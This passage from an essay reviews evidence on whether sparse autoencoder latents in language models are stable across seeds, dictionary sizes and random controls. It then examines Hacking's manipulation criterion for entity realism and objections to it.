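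Two methods can also find different directions for the same feature when both are working correctly. Suppose an activation is h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, where z₁ is how much a text concerns bridges, z₂ is how much it concerns San Francisco, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A perfect SAE would have a₁ as its decoder direction for bridges. A perfect probe for bridges would recover z₁ whatever the value of z₂, so its direction w must satisfy w·a₁ = 1 and w·a₂ = 0, which gives w = (1, −0.75). The angle between w and a₁ is 37 degrees. The probe is better compared with the SAE's encoder direction, because both are used to read a feature's value from the activation.

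A difference of means could give a different result. Suppose each property has strength 1 when present, and San Francisco comes up in 80% of the bridge texts and 30% of the others. The difference of means is then a₁ + 0.5a₂ = (1.3, 0.4), which is tilted towards the San Francisco direction, a₂. An SAE trained on the same texts might learn a direction with the same tilt, because the two topics often occur together, and the two methods would then agree more closely because they share an error.

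### The same SAE with a different seed

The easiest comparison is between two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two such SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

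The order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires first matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose measured closeness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

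By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two larger SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, shared only 30%.

These figures are far above chance. Activations in Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, and the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. But a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for calling two directions the same. Two directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

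A latent missing from one run might appear in another, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The percentage fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

### Why another study reports 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They also used Pythia-160M, and report a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero.

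The 0.80 is an average cosine, not a percentage of latents. Song and colleagues pair the decoder directions of two SAEs one-to-one, as Paulo and Belrose do, and average the cosines over all the pairs, ignoring their signs. An average of 0.80 doesn't determine how many pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. All of them would pass if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but only a third would if a third had a cosine of 1 and the rest were just under 0.7.

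The experiments also differed. Song and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match, and they used the residual stream after a different layer. Their dictionaries were half the size, with 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Song and colleagues also tried several training settings and kept the one with the highest consistency across three runs, so 0.80 reflects careful tuning and should not be expected of a typical SAE.

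Most latents in these SAEs had a fairly close partner in the other run, though a substantial minority did not. A breakdown by similarity, rather than an average, shows that about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

Song and colleagues also show that separately trained SAEs can learn different latents even when there are real units to find. They built artificial data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. Each SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. The SAEs had more latents than there were directions, and different runs used the extra ones differently. A low score between runs therefore doesn't prove that the model has no units, but it does mean that a latent from a single run might be one of the extras.

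### Stable latents and unstable ones

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed. This was enough to estimate how likely each latent is to reappear. They looked for each latent of one SAE in the other 95, comparing decoder directions with the same threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and the other 38% fell in between.

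The SAE's design makes a large difference. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for dictionaries of the same size. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Design | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
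| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU design, which is close to the formula given earlier for SAEs, is the most stable in the table but reproduces less of the activations. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues, however, found that TopK and a close variant were the most consistent of the seven designs they compared. They attribute the poor score of their ReLU SAEs to the many latents that almost never fire, which count as much as any others in an average. This may explain the conflict, although the studies also tuned their SAEs differently. A researcher could get a high consistency figure partly by choosing the design and the measure.

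Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one SAE span roughly the same region of activation space as those of another, even though few of the individual directions match, so the unstable latents are not pure noise. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same sheet of paper equally well without sharing a direction, if one uses "up" and "right" and the other uses the two diagonals.

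To check that this could happen in an SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane within it. SAEs recovered the 80 directions in almost every run. They also recovered the plane, but a latent within it had about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run.

The region that the unstable latents occupy in GPT-2 is very large. Measured by effective rank, they fill about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space has, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. So even if the real unit is sometimes a region and not a direction, agreement on a region that large is little evidence of where any one unit begins and ends. Gerasimov and colleagues add that their artificial example shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

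Other changes to training can raise the agreement, but they sometimes have drawbacks. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a 70-million-parameter model. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, the share of live latents that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty also left most latents dead. In one pair of SAEs, 16,384 latents were live without it and 1,699 with it. If the percentages apply to this pair, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative gain than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones, but they did not test this.

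### Hidden sources of agreement

A shared random seed can also create agreement between SAEs that look more independent than they are. Paulo and Belrose describe a study by Nikita Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models using a public collection of SAEs. The collection's makers later told Paulo and Belrose that they had trained all the SAEs from the same seed. Some of the matches between layers may therefore come from the shared starting weights. Nobody could have learned this by inspecting the two dictionaries, which makes it a good candidate for what Wimsatt called pseudo-robustness.

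A more recent study, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), may have a similar problem. To find out how much text an SAE needs, they compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% to 17%, then 29%. For a ReLU design, it rose from 28% to 41%, then 47%.

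Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs of latents in detail. In two of the pairs, both latents have the same index number (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). The smallest dictionaries have 16,384 entries, so each coincidence would have at most about a one in 16,000 chance if the starting weights were unrelated. The SAEs therefore probably started from the same weights. If so, the percentages measure only the effect of the amount of text, and SAEs that differed in both text and seed would probably agree less.

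### Larger and smaller dictionaries

If SAEs discovered a fixed set of units, a larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one, plus additional units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and two SAEs on Gemma 2.

Researchers took latents from a larger SAE and inserted them into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the new latent duplicated information already there, and the researchers could swap it for the latents it resembled. In the GPT-2 SAEs, latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, while the rest tended to worsen it.

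The larger dictionaries contained many latents of both kinds. The helpful ones show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some of the others were narrower versions of a latent in the smaller dictionary (feature splitting). Earlier researchers had seen a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded characters. But some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

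Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

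To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an existing one. It split a latent for Einstein into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This suggests that the Einstein latent is not a basic unit, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the second SAE has its own sparsity penalty and an SAE will split up whatever directions it receives. A model might also have a single part for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for scientists and Germany because the three often matter to the same predictions.

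Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that there is a fixed set of units. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, then under certain conditions an SAE too small to learn them all will learn the most common ones. A larger SAE should then keep those directions and add others.

They tested the prediction on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, with SAEs ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 73% of the decoder directions in one model's 4,096-latent SAE, and 69% in the other's, had a match in all five larger SAEs. Comparing when the latents fired, instead of their directions, gave 60% and 66%.

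Their results also suggest that some splitting is temporary. In one model, a latent for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as dictionaries grew, then easier again in the largest ones. This pattern disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for these.

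The coloured-shapes example, in which the nine-latent dictionary describes everything with fewer active latents, seems to contradict the theorems because it rests on a different assumption about feature strengths. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary freely, whereas in Leask and colleagues' example each property is either present or absent. A single latent for blue squares works only if blue and square always appear in the same proportion, so one direction cannot reproduce both pale blue and deep blue squares. Which assumption fits a given pair of features is an empirical question, and the answer might differ between, say, "blue square" and "Einstein".

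The two sets of results are compatible, because a stable core of common directions can exist even if most of a large dictionary depends on the researcher's choices. Around 70% of 4,096 latents is about 2,900 directions, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The models Peng and colleagues studied do not generate text, so the core might be smaller or larger in a chatbot.

### What a network with random weights shows

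Agreement is useful only if the methods would disagree when there was nothing to find. A network with random weights is a good test because it has no learned mechanisms. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, randomised in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on the original models did, and their automatic labels scored about as high.

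A likely explanation is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network produces similar vectors for repeated uses of the word "lion", so an SAE trained on those vectors can have a latent that fires on "lion" and can be labeled accurately. The latent reflects a real pattern in the text, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about lions.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones. Labels for the random model's latents could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which high label scores do not. This is the best reason to take such agreement seriously. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it has some discriminant validity.

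Checking that an SAE finds the same features with every seed, and that a random network lacks them, tests the activations and not how the model uses them. Training might leave strong, regular patterns in a layer's activations that no later layer uses. These patterns would pass both checks.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the decoder directions in one SAE had a match in another. If these matches arose only because the collections were alike, directions from a simpler method should have matched about as often. Peng and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most and has no sparsity penalty. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%, which rules out that explanation.

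So the overlap between SAEs does not come from similar text alone. Sparsity seems to make the directions repeatable, as one would expect if the model's own features were sparse. But principal component analysis, the one method here that did not assume sparsity, did not confirm the result.

### SAE latents and labelled properties

To compare an SAE with a probe directly, one would pick a property, such as whether a text mentions a bridge, and test whether the probe's direction aligns with one of the SAE's encoder directions. Most of the available evidence concerns whether some latent activates when the property is present, which is easier to test.

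Ghosh and colleagues tested their SAEs this way by choosing a labelled concept, picking the single latent that best predicted it, and measuring how accurate that latent was on its own. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as those trained on 500 million, and sometimes better. Yet for one SAE design, only 2% of the latents in the small-data SAE strictly matched those in the reference SAE.

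The two results are compatible if the same concept can be read from many different directions. Latents from two dictionaries can then both detect bridges accurately even if their directions are far apart. The agreement with the labels supports the direction claim for each latent separately, but the poor match between the dictionaries is evidence against treating either latent as *the* unit.

Peng and colleagues compared latents with known categories, including cities and biological species, at several levels of generality. On average, their two largest dictionaries had the best single latents for both broad and narrow categories, which supports their view that broad features survive in large dictionaries. But the category labels show only when a property is present, so a match with them can't show whether a latent corresponds to one of the model's own parts or just happens to fire on the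 same texts.

If SAE latents were the model's own units, one might also expect classifiers trained on them to outperform classifiers trained on raw activations. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large comparison by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which found no consistent advantage for SAEs across several difficult settings, though they did better on some datasets. This is only weak evidence against the latents, because a classifier trained on raw activations can combine as many of the model's units as it needs.

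### Agreement between different models

Different models have different activation spaces, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in another is meaningless. Researchers must instead compare latents by, for example, the texts on which they fire, or compare the overall arrangement of two dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Michael Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that identifies corresponding latents in models with different architectures.

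Shared training text could explain much of this agreement. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and any model that predicts such text well has to distinguish bridges from other objects. Researchers usually train the SAEs on similar text too, and compare latents on the same passages. Two latents that detect the word "bridge" will fire together regardless of what the models do with the word. Results from the random networks show how much of this agreement can occur without training.

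A better control could match the latents of a trained model with those of a random one, then measure how much more two trained models agree. Another could train the models themselves on text that doesn't overlap. Peng and colleagues' Wikipedia test changed the text only for the SAEs and left the model unchanged.

Even if the agreement survived these controls, it would mainly be evidence about which properties models learn to distinguish. Two models can distinguish the same properties but organize them differently, so a latent might correspond to a property that every good model represents and still have the wrong boundaries in the model being studied.

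*PhysSAE* (2026) reports something similar in networks trained to solve the differential equations of physics. Three SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable when the researcher retrained the networks themselves from new seeds. These networks may be among the systems Wimsatt warned about, which have no agreed division into parts.

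### Frequent latents and rare ones

The best predictor of whether a latent will reappear seems to be how often it fires. Song and colleagues sorted the latents of their TopK SAEs by frequency and compared each with its partner in another run:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
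| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Units with similar directions also have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had one language-model pipeline label both members of each pair and another language model rate the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with a cosine below 0.12 averaged 1.7. The labels alone are weak evidence, but here they distinguish close pairs from distant ones, which a labeller that gave plausible descriptions to everything could not do.

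Peng and colleagues also found that frequent latents were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries and to reappear when the training data changed. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents tended to appear in all nine of their SAEs. However, a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than many matched ones, so frequency does not guarantee a match.

Removing the stable latents also harms GPT-2's predictions more. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing the stable latents still worsened the predictions far more. This is evidence that GPT-2 relies on the information the stable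 latents carry as a group, but it doesn't show that the model relies on any one of them, or that their boundaries are right.

The unstable latents were more often about spelling and punctuation. Their automatic labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones. But unstable latents shouldn't all be dismissed, because Paulo and Belrose found some with clear, accurate labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

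There is good evidence that the direction of a frequently firing latent doesn't depend on the random seed, and fair evidence that it isn't specific to one dictionary size or one collection of text. This evidence comes almost entirely from SAEs, so it doesn't settle whether sparsity has put the boundaries between units in the wrong places. For latents that rarely fire, even the direction is often in doubt.

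Much of what people want to find in a model is likely to be rare. Most latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary never fired in ten million tokens, so they probably fire less often than almost anything in Song and colleagues' table, if they fire at all. The lowest row of that table, where partners are about 60 degrees apart on average, contains only 127 latents, from a much smaller model. A latent for deception that fires a few times in ten million tokens would need its own test with several seeds before anyone could assume that a second SAE would contain it.

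## Hacking's manipulation criterion and its critics

Agreement between methods can show that something exists without showing that it does anything. Hacking's other argument for realism starts from what people can do with a thing. He published it in *Experimentation and scientific realism* in 1982 and returned to it in the last chapter of *Representing and Intervening*. He concludes in favor of *entity realism*, the view that we may believe in certain unobservable entities, such as electrons, without believing that our theories about them are true.

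### Electrons as tools

Hacking got the idea from a friend's account of a Stanford University experiment that looked for free quarks, particles with one-third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. As Sankey recounts in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* (2012), the experimenters put an electric charge on a niobium ball weighing less than a ten-thousandth of a gram and then changed the charge gradually.

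Suppose the ball starts with two units of positive charge. Each electron that lands on it subtracts one unit, so the charge goes from 2 to 1 to 0 to −1. If the ball also holds a quark with a charge of one-third, the charge goes from 2⅓ to 1⅓ to ⅓ to −⅔ and never reaches zero.

When Hacking asked how the experimenters changed the charge, his friend answered that they sprayed the ball with electrons to lower the charge or with positrons (the electron's positively charged counterpart) to raise it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real," and says he has been a scientific realist ever since.

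The experiment made Hacking a realist about electrons and positrons, but not about quarks. Spraying the niobium ball with electrons or positrons changed its charge whether or not there was a quark on it. His restraint about quarks was fortunate, because other laboratories could not confirm the fractional charges that the Stanford group reported, and physicists now think that quarks occur only bound inside other particles.

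His more detailed example is PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center built in the 1970s. They wanted to know whether the weak neutral current, one form of the weak nuclear force, conserves parity, meaning that it acts the same way in mirror-image situations. An electron's spin can point along its direction of travel or against it, and these two states are mirror images. If parity were conserved, equal fractions of both kinds of electron would scatter off a target.

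The gun shone circularly polarised laser light on a crystal of gallium arsenide. The light knocked out more electrons of one spin than the other, and reversing the light's polarisation reversed which spin was in the majority. Since electrons are charged, electric fields could accelerate them and magnets could steer them to the target. Sidzińska writes in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* that nobody had foreseen that gallium arsenide would polarise electrons, and that physicists discovered this by chance in an unrelated experiment.

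In 1978 Charles Prescott and his colleagues reported that the two kinds of electron scattered differently, by about one part in ten thousand. A difference this small could have come from the equipment, since reversing the light might also have shifted the beam slightly. So they set the light to produce unpolarised electrons, and the difference disappeared. They also varied the beam's energy, which changed the angle by which the steering magnets turned the electrons' spins. At an energy where the spins should have arrived reversed, the difference changed sign.

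### Experimenting on something and experimenting with it

Prescott's group experimented *on* the weak neutral current *with* electrons. Hacking thinks that only experimenting with a thing commits an experimenter to its existence. People often test hypotheses about things whose existence they doubt. But the designers of PEGGY II relied on the electron's charge and spin at every stage to study the weak neutral current.

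One reason to think this matters is that someone experimenting on a supposed entity can adjust its description to fit the results. If a search for free quarks finds nothing, the experimenter can suppose that they are rarer than expected or stick to other materials. The builders of an electron gun have much less freedom, because they take the electron's properties from earlier work and the gun will probably fail if those properties are wrong.

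Experimenting on an entity still provides some evidence that it exists. In 1897, J. J. Thomson experimented on electrons by bending cathode rays with electric and magnetic fields to measure the ratio of their charge to their mass, and his results supported the existence of electrons. Manufacturers could later design around the electron's response to a magnet, and they used the same bending to draw pictures on television screens.

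In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller asks why spraying electrons to study bosons (here, the particles thought to carry the weak neutral current) should be better evidence that electrons are real than spraying them to make a television picture. It probably isn't, because what matters is that the designer relied on properties established elsewhere to produce a different effect, and a television set has to work too. Hacking's examples come from laboratories because physicists there want to investigate a less certain part of nature.

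Hacking calls the properties that designers rely on *home truths*. They are low-level facts about what a thing does, such as its mass, charge and spin, and he contrasts them with full theories of what it is. He points out that PEGGY II would still work if physicists had to radically revise quantum electrodynamics, their theory of how electrons and light interact.

### What kind of argument it is

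Hacking never lists his premises. Miller finds five ways to read him, which differ in what one has to accept before the conclusion follows.

The most familiar reading treats Hacking's argument as a *no-miracles argument*. Hilary Putnam defended realism about science in general by saying that it is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Larry Laudan replied with a long list of theories that were successful but false. On this reading, Hacking restricts Putnam's argument to the entities that experimenters use. He then has to assume both that we may believe the best explanation of a success and that building things with electrons is a different kind of success from that of the theories on Laudan's list.

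An *indispensability argument* starts from the fact that experimenters can't help treating their tools as real. Its main premise is that belief should be consistent with action, so people who can't avoid acting as if electrons exist ought to believe in them. The conclusion that electrons do exist also requires the premises that the rest of us should defer to experimenters and that what we rationally must believe about physical things is true. Miller doubts both, and notes that by a similar argument everyone should defer to the clergy about God.

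Hacking raised the worry that good experimenters might simply have the kind of mind that turns whatever it thinks about into an object. He answered that they don't believe in every theoretical entity, only in those they use. Miller replies that experimenters might have the kind of mind that turns whatever it *uses* into an object.

Margaret Morrison suggested in 1990 that Hacking's argument might be *transcendental*, meaning that it works back from a practice nobody disputes to what must be true for that practice to be possible. The argument would then need the premise that experiments like Prescott's would be impossible without electrons. This is a very strong claim, and Hacking at most sketches how to prove it. Morrison also describes physicists who used quarks to study charm, a property of some particles, before they were convinced that quarks existed. If she is right, scientists can use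 something as a tool without firmly believing that it exists.

The *Vichian* reading is named after the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that we know what we can make. It assumes that being able to produce effects reliably with something is enough to know it. Miller cites Martin Carrier, who doubts this because scientists sometimes produce an effect without fully understanding its causes, and may not know how a change in background conditions would alter the effect.

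Finally, Hacking may be simply pointing to laboratory practice rather than making an argument, as Samuel Johnson kicked a stone to show that matter is real. Sidzińska welcomes this reading and adds that people who take ibuprofen for a headache already show that they accept that ibuprofen is real. But Putnam, reviewing Hacking's book in the London Review of Books, observed that Johnson's target, Bishop Berkeley, accepted that there were stones to kick. Kicking a stone can't settle whether it is anything more than a series of sense-impressions, which is what Berkeley doubted.

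The no-miracles reading is the most useful of the five, although Hacking rejects it. He says physicists don't infer that electrons are real from the success of their instruments, because they believed in electrons before they built the instruments. That may be right about when they came to believe, but it doesn't settle what justifies the belief. An engineer trusts steel before she builds a bridge, and if the bridge then carries traffic for fifty years, that is further evidence that she was right. Sankey, following David Resnik, likewise concludes that Hacking infers the existence of electrons as the best explanation of experimental success.

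If Hacking's argument is read as an inference to the best explanation, anyone who distrusts such inferences will distrust his argument too. But on this reading, critics can also challenge a particular claim of manipulation by looking for another explanation of why the device worked.

### Whether one needs a theory first

Alan Musgrave mocked the idea of believing in entities without theories by saying that he believed in hobgoblins but had no beliefs about what they were like or what they did. He argued that believing in something while believing nothing about it amounts to believing nothing. Resnik (1994), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, makes the related point that nobody can reasonably claim to be using an entity as a tool without some evidence of what it causes.

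Hacking can accept both points, because he thinks we know an enormous amount about how electrons behave. He claims that this knowledge survives changes of theory. Thomson, Lorentz, Bohr and Millikan had different theories of the electron, but he thinks they were all investigating the same thing. Physicists today also use incompatible models of electrons for different purposes without supposing that any is literally true.

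Morrison objects that home truths cannot be separated from theories in this way, because scientists learn them as parts of larger theories. Thomson, for example, knew nothing of spin. Physicists proposed it in the 1920s to explain details of atomic spectra, and fifty years later the designers of PEGGY II treated it as a fact.

Sidzińska replies that home truths and theoretical claims differ in how they are used. Experimenters take a home truth for granted in a given experiment and use the experiment to test a theoretical claim, so the same statement can start as a theory and become a home truth. This is plausible, but a home truth also needs support from experiments other than the one that relies on it, since researchers can take poor assumptions for granted, as modellers of group selection did for years with the same unrealistic ones.

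Hacking faces the related problem of explaining how the word "electron" refers to anything. He relies on a causal theory of reference, in which a word can refer to whatever causes a certain effect, even if people describe that cause badly. Sankey points out that, in the simplest version of this theory, a scientific term always refers to something if the effect has a cause. "Phlogiston", the eighteenth-century name for a substance supposed to escape from burning things, would then refer to whatever does cause burning. Denying that phlogiston exists requires specifying which properties something must have to count as phlogiston. Ruyant similarly observes in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice* that entity realists need some minimal description of what they manipulate.

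Richard Reiner and Robert Pierson identified a further gap in Hacking's argument in 1995. Even if PEGGY II would not have worked unless something unobservable was coming out of the crystal, it takes a second inference to conclude that this something belongs to exactly one kind, "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds" (quoted in Gelfert, *Manipulative success and the unreal*, 2003).

There is good evidence that electrons are a single kind of thing. Electrons from a hot wire, a crystal or a decaying nucleus have the same charge and mass, and a magnet bends their paths in the same way if they are moving at the same speed. If there were several kinds, we would expect some device to separate them. But this evidence comes from many experiments with many sources, and a single successful device cannot provide it.

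So the criterion still requires theoretical claims, but it limits how many, since the description need only cover the properties that the device relies on.

### Success under the wrong description

People can also succeed by manipulating something other than what they think they are manipulating. G-protein coupled receptors are proteins in cell membranes through which cells respond to adrenaline, smells and many drugs. Ann-Sophie Barwich and Karim Bschir argued in 2017 that the history of these receptors shows how hard it can be to know what one is manipulating.

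In 1948 the pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist compared the effects of several adrenaline-like drugs on different tissues. The drugs ranked in one order of strength on some tissues and a different order on the rest, so he proposed two types of receptor, alpha and beta, though neither had been isolated. In the 1960s James Black used this idea to develop propranolol, a drug that slows the heart by blocking beta receptors. Pharmacologists were now using a supposed receptor to control something else, which is close to what Hacking asks for.

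The description was partly wrong, because there is more than one beta receptor. The main type in the heart is now called beta-1, and the main type in the airways is called beta-2. Propranolol blocks both, which is why it can be dangerous for people with asthma. Biochemists cloned the gene for a beta-2 receptor only in 1986, and found that the protein resembled rhodopsin, which detects light in the eye.

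Barwich and Bschir conclude that manipulability means little as a criterion until scientists have decided which measurable effects belong to which object. For example, a slower heartbeat showed that propranolol affected the body, but other work was needed to establish that it acted on a receptor, and on how many receptors it acted.

Sidzińska reports Hasok Chang's argument that earlier chemists did manipulate what they called phlogiston. They could turn a metal's ore-like "calx" into shiny metal by heating it with charcoal, and they thought the charcoal gave the calx phlogiston. Chemists now say the charcoal removes oxygen from it. The procedure works under both descriptions, so its success could not show which was right.

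Suppose a researcher builds a device that relies on certain properties of an entity. Before testing it, she gives a probability of 0.4 to the entity existing as she describes it, 0.2 to a different entity having all those properties, and 0.4 to nothing having them. The device would work with probability 0.8 in either of the first two cases and 0.02 in the third. If it works, her probabilities become about 0.66, 0.33 and 0.02. She can then be almost certain that something with those properties exists, but her description is still only twice as likely as its rival.

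More devices relying on the same properties won't change this ratio. Suppose instead that she builds a device that relies on a property only her entity has, and that it would work with probability 0.8 if her description is correct and 0.02 otherwise. If this device also works, the probability that her description is correct rises to about 0.99. Drugs that act much more strongly on beta-1 than on beta-2 receptors are devices of this sort, because they could not have worked as intended if there were only one beta receptor.

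Sidzińska answers the objection by arguing that anyone who produces an effect must be gripping something real, even if "loosely, crudely, or gripping more than one joint at a time". She cites Robert Nola's example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna who thought that "cadaveric particles" on doctors' hands were causing childbed fever. The particles were bacteria, and Semmelweis had no theory of infection, but deaths fell sharply when he had the doctors wash their hands after examining corpses.

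But the case also shows the danger of identifying a cause too loosely. In a well-known account by the philosopher Carl Hempel, Semmelweis and his colleagues once disinfected their hands, examined a woman with a festering cancer, and then examined twelve others after only an ordinary wash. Eleven of the twelve died. The label "cadaveric" was too narrow, because the bacteria could come from living patients as well as corpses.

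Sidzińska accepts that manipulation shows only that some entity or entities are at work, not which. As Putnam wrote in his review, "What we manipulate does not carry its own description". This concession saves Hacking's criterion from refutation but leaves it weaker than his slogan suggests, because "If you can spray them" already assumes that one knows what "them" refers to.

### Holes in a semiconductor

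Gelfert's objection is different. He describes things that physicists manipulate with great precision and describe correctly, but that he thinks do not exist.

In a solid, electrons can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands. When a band is almost full, the few empty places in it, or *holes*, behave like positively charged particles. If an electron moves left to fill a hole, the hole moves right. A bubble rising through water is similar, because only the water moves but the bubble is much easier to track.

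John Bardeen and Walter Brattain encountered holes while building the first transistor in 1947. Their device amplified a current only when they connected it with the opposite polarity from the one they had planned. It behaved as if they had injected positive particles instead of electrons. They could control the effect reliably, and the electronics industry has relied on holes ever since. Physicists also use *excitons*, which they often describe as an electron bound to a hole, to study materials much as they use atoms.

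Holes and excitons are *quasi-particles*, patterns in the behaviour of very many electrons, each acting like a single particle. Gelfert argues that they pass Hacking's test as well as electrons do. But he also takes it as a home truth about solids that electrons are the only real things moving freely in them. Entity realism would then both require belief in holes and rule them out, so he calls it incoherent.

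Sidzińska replies that a nonexistent thing can't cause anything, so the experimenters must have been manipulating something else that was real, in this case the electrons. Gelfert would largely agree, since he says that the causal powers of quasi-particles are real but belong to the electrons as a group. But this reply makes the criterion less informative, because manipulating a hole would then show only that something in the crystal exists.

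A better reply is to argue that holes are real. Gelfert's argument depends on ranking basic entities above those derived from them, and Hacking's criterion contains no such rule. Gelfert accepts atoms and strands of DNA because they are made of smaller real things, whereas a hole is an absence. But physicists can measure a hole's charge and effective mass, and a magnetic field deflects a current of holes as it would deflect positive particles. Anyone who treated the current as freely moving negative electrons would predict the wrong sign for the resulting voltage.

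This reply also has a problem, because a hole is not independent in the way an electron is. Unlike an electron, it cannot leave the crystal and cross a vacuum, and its effective mass depends on the crystal it is in. Gelfert adds that the experimenter cannot tell from the manipulation alone that she is using a collective effect. To know that, she needs a theory of how electrons behave in solids.

Whether holes count as "real" matters less than what one expects them to do. An engineer can design a working transistor around holes, but she could not remove them from the semiconductor and store them, and Hacking's criterion gives no reason to expect that failure. Manipulating holes supports a claim about what they do inside semiconductors. Other evidence has to establish whether they can exist anywhere else.

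### Things nobody can manipulate

The objections so far concern things that pass the test too easily. Morrison and Dudley Shapere argue that the test also excludes too much. For example, nobody can manipulate a distant star, but few people doubt that stars exist.

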